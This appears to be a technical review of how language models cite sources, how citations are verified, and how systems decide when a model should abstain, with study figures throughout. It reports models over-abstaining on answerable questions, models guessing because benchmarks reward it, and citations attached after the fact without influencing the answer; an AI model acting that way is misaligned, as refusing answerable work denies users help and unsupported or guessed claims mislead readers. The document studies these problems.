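GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 both score about 98% under the quotation rule, but GPT-5.4 scores twice as high as Claude Opus 5 when the quotation has to support the whole claim.

Most of the gap comes from details that the quotation leaves out. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to cover, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length.

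A claim that fails the strict rule may still have support elsewhere in the supplied text. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the rest of that text for the missing support, and it found enough for about three quarters of the failed Claude Opus 5 claims. A system that checks claims only against short quotations will therefore flag many supported claims. Checking against all the supplied text flags fewer of them, but readers then have to search more text to confirm a claim.

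Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge about as closely as they agreed with each other, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.81 and 0.86. The questions came from the guidelines, so results on ordinary questions could well be worse.

Rao and colleagues conclude from a summary of earlier research that prompting alone does not produce reliable citations. It now seems enough to make the larger models here copy quotations reliably, but it still does not make them reliably choose quotations that support the whole claim. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that their quotations had to support every point, most improved, but the gap between copying and choosing remained.

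### Matching quotations

A program can check an exact quotation with a text search, but trivial differences can make a real quotation fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore also accepted differences in capitals and minor symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share of acceptable quotations from 44.8% to 69.0%, while Claude Opus 5's share barely changed.

A quotation can also fail to match because of how the source text was stored. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits with about 5.4 million supporting quotations. A text search found 90.1% of them in the stored sources. Some of the rest came from appendices that the pipeline had never saved in the column it searched, and excluding those quotations raised the share to 93.5%. Others failed because the database puts a backslash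 before every quotation mark. Reading a sample of failed matches can show whether the model or the stored text caused them.

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared two ways to enforce correct quotations. In one, the software limits the model's next token to text that occurs in the source document, so it cannot misquote. In the other, the model writes freely and the software then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar stretch of the document, provided the two are similar enough. It measures similarity by the Jaccard index:

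J = words in both texts / distinct words in either text

The software makes the replacement if J is at least 0.7. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 out of 100 for picking the right evidence with prompting alone, 55.1 with limited tokens and 61.9 with replacement. But with Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, both methods lowered the score from 28.8 to about 21. When tokens were limited on ASQA, the model also ran out of retries about 40% of the time and returned a message that it could not answer.

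Replacement can hide a serious error. If a model drops the word "not" from an eleven-word sentence with no repeated words, the index is still 10 / 11, or 0.91. The software would restore the original sentence, which would then contradict the claim next to it. An entailment check should therefore come after the replacement.

### Entailment checks in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* introduced ALCE, an early benchmark for answers that cite numbered passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues posted the paper in May 2023, shortly before Feldman and colleagues posted their experiment. ALCE split its sources into 100-word passages and used a separate model to decide whether the cited passages implied each sentence of the answer.

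For citation recall, a sentence passes if its cited passages, read together, imply it. Irrelevant citations lower citation precision. A citation is irrelevant if it does not imply the sentence on its own and the remaining citations still do without it. In the minimum-wage example, sources 4182 and 7305 together imply the answer, so the sentence passes. Adding source 2968, which is about cities and therefore irrelevant, would lower precision but leave recall unchanged.

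The ChatGPT model of the time had a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA and 51.1% on ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but two findings about the check itself still matter.

Using an automatic check to choose answers makes the check less reliable as a measure of those answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample of ASQA answers that people also judged, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. The selection partly favored answers on which the check was wrong. On ELI5 the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. A system that uses an entailment check to filter or rewrite its answers needs a different check, or human readers, to measure the result.

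Gao and colleagues also showed that an answer that copies the top search result and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score. Such an answer can pass each of the four rules above even if it does not address the question. Relevance therefore needs its own test, as in FACTS Grounding.

### Citing during or after the answer

A model can cite sources as it writes, or the system can look for them once the answer is finished. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing during generation takes a single pass but depends on the model following the citation format, while tracing sources afterwards works with models that haven't been trained to cite but needs a second stage of computation. Searching before the model writes is more common than searching afterwards, accounting for 58% of the approaches that use outside evidence, compared with 18%, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*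 (2025).

ALCE found that adding citations after the answer was written worked poorly. ChatGPT first answered without any passages, and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall on ASQA was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages from the start, though the answers were nearly as correct. Recall was low because correct sentences written from training often resembled none of the available passages, so the program had nothing suitable to attach.

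Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four methods that write citations along with the answer and four that add them afterwards, using four datasets and mostly the small model Llama 3.1 8B. People judged 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards to be fully backed by their sources, against 69% of the others. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes work.

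The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed in more than timing. ALCE attached the nearest passage, whereas the 2025 study's most advanced method for adding citations later searched repeatedly and verified each one. The 2025 results also varied by task. On FEVER, a set of claims to fact-check, citing during generation was more accurate but found far fewer of the expected sources. Good retrieval improved both kinds of method and seems to matter more than when citations are added.

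Saxena and colleagues also report that 37% of answers with later citations and 41% of the others had hallucinated citations. These rates count real sources outside the reference collection as hallucinated, and they average in methods that had no search, so they are not comparable with the 0.5% rate of nonexistent identifiers in VetScore, where the models were given the sources.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

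A citation can pass an entailment check without showing where the answer came from. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it. A citation found after the answer is complete cannot meet this condition if the model was never given the passage.

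Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to cite supplied documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. Among the cases where the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it:

- 12% of the time when the document was a random one,
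- 57% of the time when the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it, and
- 55% of the time when the model had cited the document for something else.

The 57% figure is the share of planted phrases that led the model to cite the altered passage, in the condition where this happened most. The abstract instead says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and Rao and colleagues repeat the figure as a share of citations in RAG output. The model may also have taken its answer from the original passage and cited the altered one as well. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it does not measure how often models answer from memory.

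van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the probability of a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the responsible parts of the network by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Citing and answering thus seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this one small model on single-fact questions.

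Whether the model took a claim from the passage or from its training hardly matters when deciding whether to accept a single answer, because a passage that supports the claim is good evidence for it either way. It matters more for predicting what will happen when the documents change, since a model that answers from training may keep giving last year's dose. The false-context condition described earlier can show whether a model does this.

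### Built-in citation features

Developers no longer have to build all of this themselves. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a Claude API feature that splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. The model cites these sentences in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location, such as a range of characters or pages. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the supplied documents.

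This guarantee makes random tags unnecessary for catching invented sources. Because the software extracts the quotation instead of having the model write it, the quotation should also match the source. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, compares the feature to an earlier pattern called Deterministic Quoting and considers such quotations relatively robust protection against hallucinated details. That goes too far if nobody reads them. A valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that supports only half the claim, as the verified quotations in the guideline study did. (Zhang and colleagues used ordinary prompts, so their figures don't measure how well this feature works.)

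The feature also does not guarantee a citation for every claim. If a prompt asks only for JSON, a structured data format, the answer may contain few citations or none. For data extraction, Anthropic advises developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation. A program that checks citations therefore needs a rule for sentences without one.

### Tagging-Augmented Generation

Some systems instead use tags to help a model find facts in a long context. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) adds tags that describe what a text contains, such as one marking "Marie Curie" as a person. These tags do not identify a passage, so a program cannot use them to check where a claim came from.

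Pal and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it in different words. If the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question might be which character has been to Dresden. These are the accuracy figures with 32,000 tokens of text:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 32.7% | 45.6% |
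| Definitions of the tags in the prompt, but no tags in the text | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| Definitions, and tags from a standard name-recognition program | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Definitions, and tags based on the benchmark's own keywords | 38.5% | 52.4% |

The headline gain of 17% is relative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, from 32.7% to 38.5%, and about two thirds of that increase came from the definitions alone. The best tags were also based on the keywords that the benchmark's designers had used to write the hidden sentences, and a real user would not have those keywords. With the standard program's tags, both models did slightly worse than with definitions alone.

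On NovelQA, which asks about whole novels, the reported gain of 2.9% on questions that combine several facts is also relative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on these questions rose from 48.7% to 50.1% when it was given definitions but the text had no tags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on questions of detail fell from 84.1% to 81.3% when the text had tags. The results suggest that telling a model what kinds of things to look for can help with long texts, but they are weak evidence that the tags themselves help.

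## Flagging questions that the model or its context cannot answer

Once a system has a draft answer, it can give the answer plainly, give it with a warning or abstain. To choose among these, the system needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and its operator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A working link or a valid tag isn't enough to make this choice.

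### The threshold rule

The paper behind OpenAI's account of why language models hallucinate, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, turns this choice into a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

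p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The right-hand side is positive only when p is greater than t, so, as with AA-Omniscience's net score, answering pays only above a threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

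A third option is to answer with a warning. Suppose a correct answer with a warning scores only 0.6 points, because the reader still has to check it, and a wrong one loses only 0.6, because the reader may catch the error. If a wrong answer without a warning still loses 3, the best choice is to abstain below 50% confidence, warn between 50% and about 86%, and answer plainly above that. The point values are invented, but they illustrate how the option to warn generally raises the confidence needed for a plain answer, here from 75% to about 86%.

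Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold and the penalty in the question. Otherwise, one model may answer more often than another only because it answers as if the penalty were smaller, and the test can't rank the two fairly. Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask the same questions at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 and check that the model answers fewer of them at 0.9 and gets a larger share of those right.

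### Does ordinary scoring cause hallucination?

Most benchmarks score plain accuracy, which is the same rule with t = 0, so a wrong guess loses no points. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under accuracy scoring it gets slightly more points on average than "I don't know". With t = 0.75, a random date would lose almost 3 points on average.

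Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who tune their models for such benchmarks will favor the guesser, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh this. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

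Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of where the errors come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, which ordinary pretraining encourages. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, so Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable.

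*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues the opposite, that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, although it agrees that scoring makes the problem worse. The disagreement is partly about what a useful model is. A model can always avoid a false answer by abstaining, but to avoid every false answer it might have to abstain so often that nobody would use it.

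A more serious objection is that we still lack good evidence of cause. Naboulsi tested a related idea, that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in models with further training, which is consistent with that idea. But he had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. He concludes that rewards may be the cause but that proving it would require changing the reward during training. The argument about guessing is mathematically sound and probably explains some of the behavior of real models, but nobody has measured how much.

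### What the signals need and what they miss

A threshold is only useful with some way to estimate whether an answer is right. These are the main signals a system can use:

| Signal | What it needs | What it detects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reply "not in the context" | A prompt | Context that clearly lacks the answer | False context that seems to contain it |
| A missing tag | Tagged context and a program to check it | Answers that cite none of the supplied passages | A valid tag on a wrong claim |
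| Disagreement between repeated answers | Several runs per question | Guesses that vary | An error that the model repeats |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Answers that the model gave low probability | Wrong answers with high probability |
| Internal activations | The model's weights and labeled examples | Questions that have no answer | Wrong answers to questions that have one |

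The missing tag is the cheapest of these to check. The others have new evidence from 2026.

### Instructions under misleading context

Setiawan compared five ways of getting small models to abstain. All five restrict the model to the supplied passages. The simplest doesn't mention abstaining, the second tells the model to abstain if the passages are insufficient, and the third also tells it to reason first about whether they are sufficient. The last two compare the passages with the model's answers from memory.

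He uses two measures. One is the share of questions that a model answers when it should abstain, which he calls HwSA (hallucination when should abstain). The other is the false abstention cost, or FAC. To calculate it, he takes the questions that a model answers correctly with good context and the plain instruction to abstain, and counts how many of them it abstains on under another policy. These are averages over three models and two question sets:

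| Policy | Answered despite misleading context | False abstentions with good context | Answered with good context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% by definition | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

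Models instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer. When one passage contained a planted falsehood, they answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the falsehood. The models were told to judge whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, and a passage can meet that condition even if it is false.

The instruction also suppressed correct answers, which the 0% in the second row doesn't show. With good context, it lowered the share of questions answered by 12.4 points. Of the 378 answers that turned into abstentions, 45.8%, or about 173, had been correct.

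Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught most of the planted falsehoods but discarded about half of the good answers. Some of those probably differed from the model's memory only in wording, because the comparison counts shared words. The check also rejects correct passages that update what the model learned in training, although such updates are a common reason for supplying context. If the model abstains without context, as Phi-4-mini did on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, there is nothing to compare. Setiawan presents these two checks as diagnostic tools, not finished remedies. His models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for large commercial models.

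### Disagreement between repeated answers

When a model guesses an answer, it often gives a different one if the question is repeated. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the statements in the original answer. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models that run on a company's servers. The model has to choose its tokens with some randomness, or every run may give the same answer.

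Semantic entropy, from 2024, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share p_i of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, the entropy is about 1.03. A system flags the question when the entropy is above a chosen cutoff.

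Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show when disagreement between a model's answers helps detect errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so the entropy of its answers is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the right answer is 1. Two distinct answers can't give an entropy above 0.69, and the entropy would have been close to 0 if nearly all ten answers had been 2. A majority vote would have picked a wrong answer however the ten split. Repeating a question can't expose an error that comes from a common misconception or from a false passage supplied in every run.

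Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared semantic entropy with other signals on ten open models. They report AUROC, the probability that a signal scores a random question of one kind higher than a random question of the other. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.42 to 0.60 across models, while agreement between different models averaged 0.67.

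These results are weak evidence against using semantic entropy for its usual purpose. The task was to separate questions that have an answer from questions that don't, whereas semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary. It is 0 both when a model replies "I don't know" ten times and when it gives the right answer ten times.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Using token probabilities takes less compute because it needs only one run. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) averages the log probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens in its answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. On 700 short factual questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 in six small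 open models.

They then used the score to train the models to abstain. Training examples with low scores got the answer "I'm not sure", and the rest kept the model's own answer, so nobody had to label which answers were correct. They compared this method with training on labels, setting the threshold so that both methods answered about the same share of questions, and detected no difference. A small difference could easily have gone unnoticed, so the methods may not be equally good.

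After training, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. If the untrained model answered all 700, it gave about 312 wrong answers and 388 correct ones. The trained model gave about 44 wrong answers and 222 correct ones. That is about 268 fewer errors and 166 fewer correct answers, or about three correct answers lost for every five errors avoided.

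The study also reports that useful abstentions outnumbered wasted ones by about seven to one, and that 36% of all questions got a wrong answer with a score too high to flag. Neither figure fits the thresholds in its main comparison, where at most about 7% of questions got a wrong answer. Both must come from a much looser threshold, which would produce few wasted abstentions but leave many wrong answers unflagged.

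Token probabilities have other problems. A model may split its probability between several correct wordings, which makes a well-known fact look uncertain. Further training can also make the probabilities less accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-4's were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards. Some hosted services don't provide probabilities at all.

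A system can ask the model to state its confidence. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, has the model list the information that a question requires, rate its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answer only if the average reaches a cutoff. He tested eleven models on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. With a cutoff of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions.

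The stated numbers are not probabilities, though. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, so few averages fell between those values. A cutoff of 0.75 on such a scale is therefore not the same as t = 0.75, and a tester has to find out what effect each cutoff has.

### Internal activations

A model's internal values can contain information about whether a question has an answer even when the reply doesn't reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues examined the scores a model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. They separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", from all the others. The "commit-abstain margin" is the highest score among the other tokens minus the highest score among the abstention tokens. A positive margin indicates that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

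The questions came from three sets: open questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions from which the researchers had removed a necessary document. Each set also contained answerable questions. The margin separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The model answered in those cases even though its internal values were generally lower than for answerable questions.

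To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and feed-forward layer an adjustable gate, then trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The training also pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure mattered to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that promoted answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

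A small classifier that reads these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Hallucination fell much less, from 29.6% of unanswerable questions to about 24.5%. The published averages imply the second figure if half of the test questions were answerable, a split that fits the baseline figures exactly. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions.

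The classifier still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets it had not trained on. But it needs the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. It also doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an incorrect birthday for a person whose birthday is on record.

### Questions about things that do not exist

If a concept doesn't exist, any specific claim about it is made up, so a tester doesn't need a reference answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used a program to recombine parts of real names into 62,411 such concepts, including "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. A language model judged whether each response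 was an abstention, and any other response counted as a hallucination.

Six open models hallucinated on 33.4% of the questions about meaning but on only 16.2% of the questions about existence. A question such as "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists, and the models often went along with it. The gap was wider for some newer models on a smaller set of invented technical terms:

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" |
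|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Larger models did not always hallucinate less. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated on 50.9% of the questions about meaning, nearly twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often on common concepts that do exist, so their low rates partly reflect general caution.

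The difference between the two columns suggests a simple extra check, asking separately whether the thing exists before asking anything else about it. Jung and Gonen didn't test this as a filter, and it could wrongly block questions about obscure but real things. They report that commercial assistants with web search often abstain correctly because the search finds nothing.

An abstention can also contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found hallucinated details in 11 (17%). When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then offered a made-up incident from 2017 as an alternative. A program that stops checking once it finds "I'm not aware of" will miss these invented details.

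Models that abstained more on invented concepts also abstained more on rare real ones. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common real concepts. Invented concepts are therefore a reasonable first test of whether a model will abstain on obscure subjects, although models in HalluHard's smaller experiment abstained more readily on invented items than on obscure real ones.

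### Missing images, documents and options

Another way to create an unanswerable question is to remove something it depends on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The older o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

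The same method works for documents. A tester takes a question such as "What notice period does the attached contract require?", removes the contract and leaves the question's wording unchanged. The model should respond that no contract is attached. An answer of "thirty days" is invented, even if it happens to match the contract. The tester should also run each question with the document in place, because a model that always claims the attachment is missing would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester should leave out questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as one about a famous chart.

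In a live system, attachments go missing because an upload fails or a scanned page yields no text. A program can check for an empty file before it calls the model, which is more reliable than depending on the model to detect one.

In a multiple-choice test, the missing item can be the correct option. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions from research papers on the Arctic with the help of language models. One version of each question has the correct answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The other version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Eight models answered both versions three times each. These are the results for five of them:

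| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 29.8% |

Astra had the best overall score of the eight models but abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option. Removing that option raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 points, the largest change for any model. A tester who used only the questions without a correct option would see Astra correctly abstain 74% of the time, but would not learn that it abstained nearly as often when it should have answered.

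The scoring also rewards frequent abstention. Half of the questions have no correct option, so a program that always abstained would make the right choice 50% of the time, and only Astra did better. That program would beat Astra on the benchmark's abstention F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of abstentions, by 0.67 to 0.62.

Astra's caution helps or hurts its score depending on how wrong answers are counted. The published figures imply that, when a correct option was present, Astra got about 34 questions in 100 right and 3 wrong, while 5.6 Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, 5.6 Sol does much better, but if a point is deducted for each wrong answer, Astra leads by about 31 to 16.

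No Arctic scientist reviewed the questions, so some of the options marked correct may be wrong, and abstaining on those questions would be reasonable. Choosing an abstention option from a list is easier than volunteering "I don't know" in an open conversation, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary chat.

### Setting and reporting a threshold

A tester can set the threshold for any of these signals in the same way:

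1. Collect questions like those that users will ask. Include some with no answer, some with missing attachments and some with misleading context, and note which is which.
2. Split them at random into a tuning set and a held-out set, keeping related questions together.
3. Decide how many points, k, a wrong answer should cost if a correct one earns 1.
4. Run the model with abstention switched off, and record its answer and the signal for each question.
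5. For each possible cutoff, count the correct answers C and the wrong answers W that would remain, and calculate C − k × W.
6. Choose the cutoff with the highest score on the tuning set, then apply it unchanged to the held-out set.
7. Report the held-out results only, and repeat the process when the model, the prompt or the search system changes.

Step 4 matters because the tester can't tell that an abstention was unnecessary without knowing what the model would have answered. If the signal depends on a prompt that changes the answers, as Şenol's does, the tester also has to run the complete system at each cutoff.

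Şenol's published averages show how the best cutoff depends on k. The last three columns give the score per 100 questions.

| Cutoff | Correct | Wrong | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer) | 86.9% | 13.1% | 73.8 | 47.6 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 | 83.6% | 10.9% | 72.7 | 50.9 | −14.5 |
| 0.8 | 83.2% | 10.5% | 72.7 | 51.7 | −11.3 |
| 0.9 | 78.7% | 8.9% | 69.8 | 52.0 | −1.4 |

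If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering everything scores best. With a 3-point penalty, the 0.9 cutoff beats 0.8, but by far too little to matter. With a 9-point penalty, every row has a negative score, so a system with these results would do better to pass every question to a person. The 0.9 cutoff avoids about four wrong answers per 100 questions but gives up about eight correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2 points.

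The choice of cutoff also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. A test in which half the questions are unanswerable will favor a stricter cutoff than a service in which only 5% are. If the tester includes extra unanswerable questions to get a precise rate, they should weight answerable and unanswerable questions by their shares of real use when choosing the cutoff.

If the system also gives warnings, the report needs a separate error rate for answers with a warning. If those answers are wrong no more often than answers without one, the warnings don't help readers spot errors.

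A report on 1,000 held-out questions might read:

> Of 900 questions that the supplied documents could answer, the system answered 765 correctly and 27 wrongly, and abstained on 108. With abstention switched off, it answered 80 of those 108 correctly, so it abstained on 9.5% of the 845 questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Of 100 questions that the documents could not answer, it abstained on 88 and invented an answer to 12. We chose the cutoff on a separate set of questions, scoring each correct answer as +1 and each wrong answer as −3.
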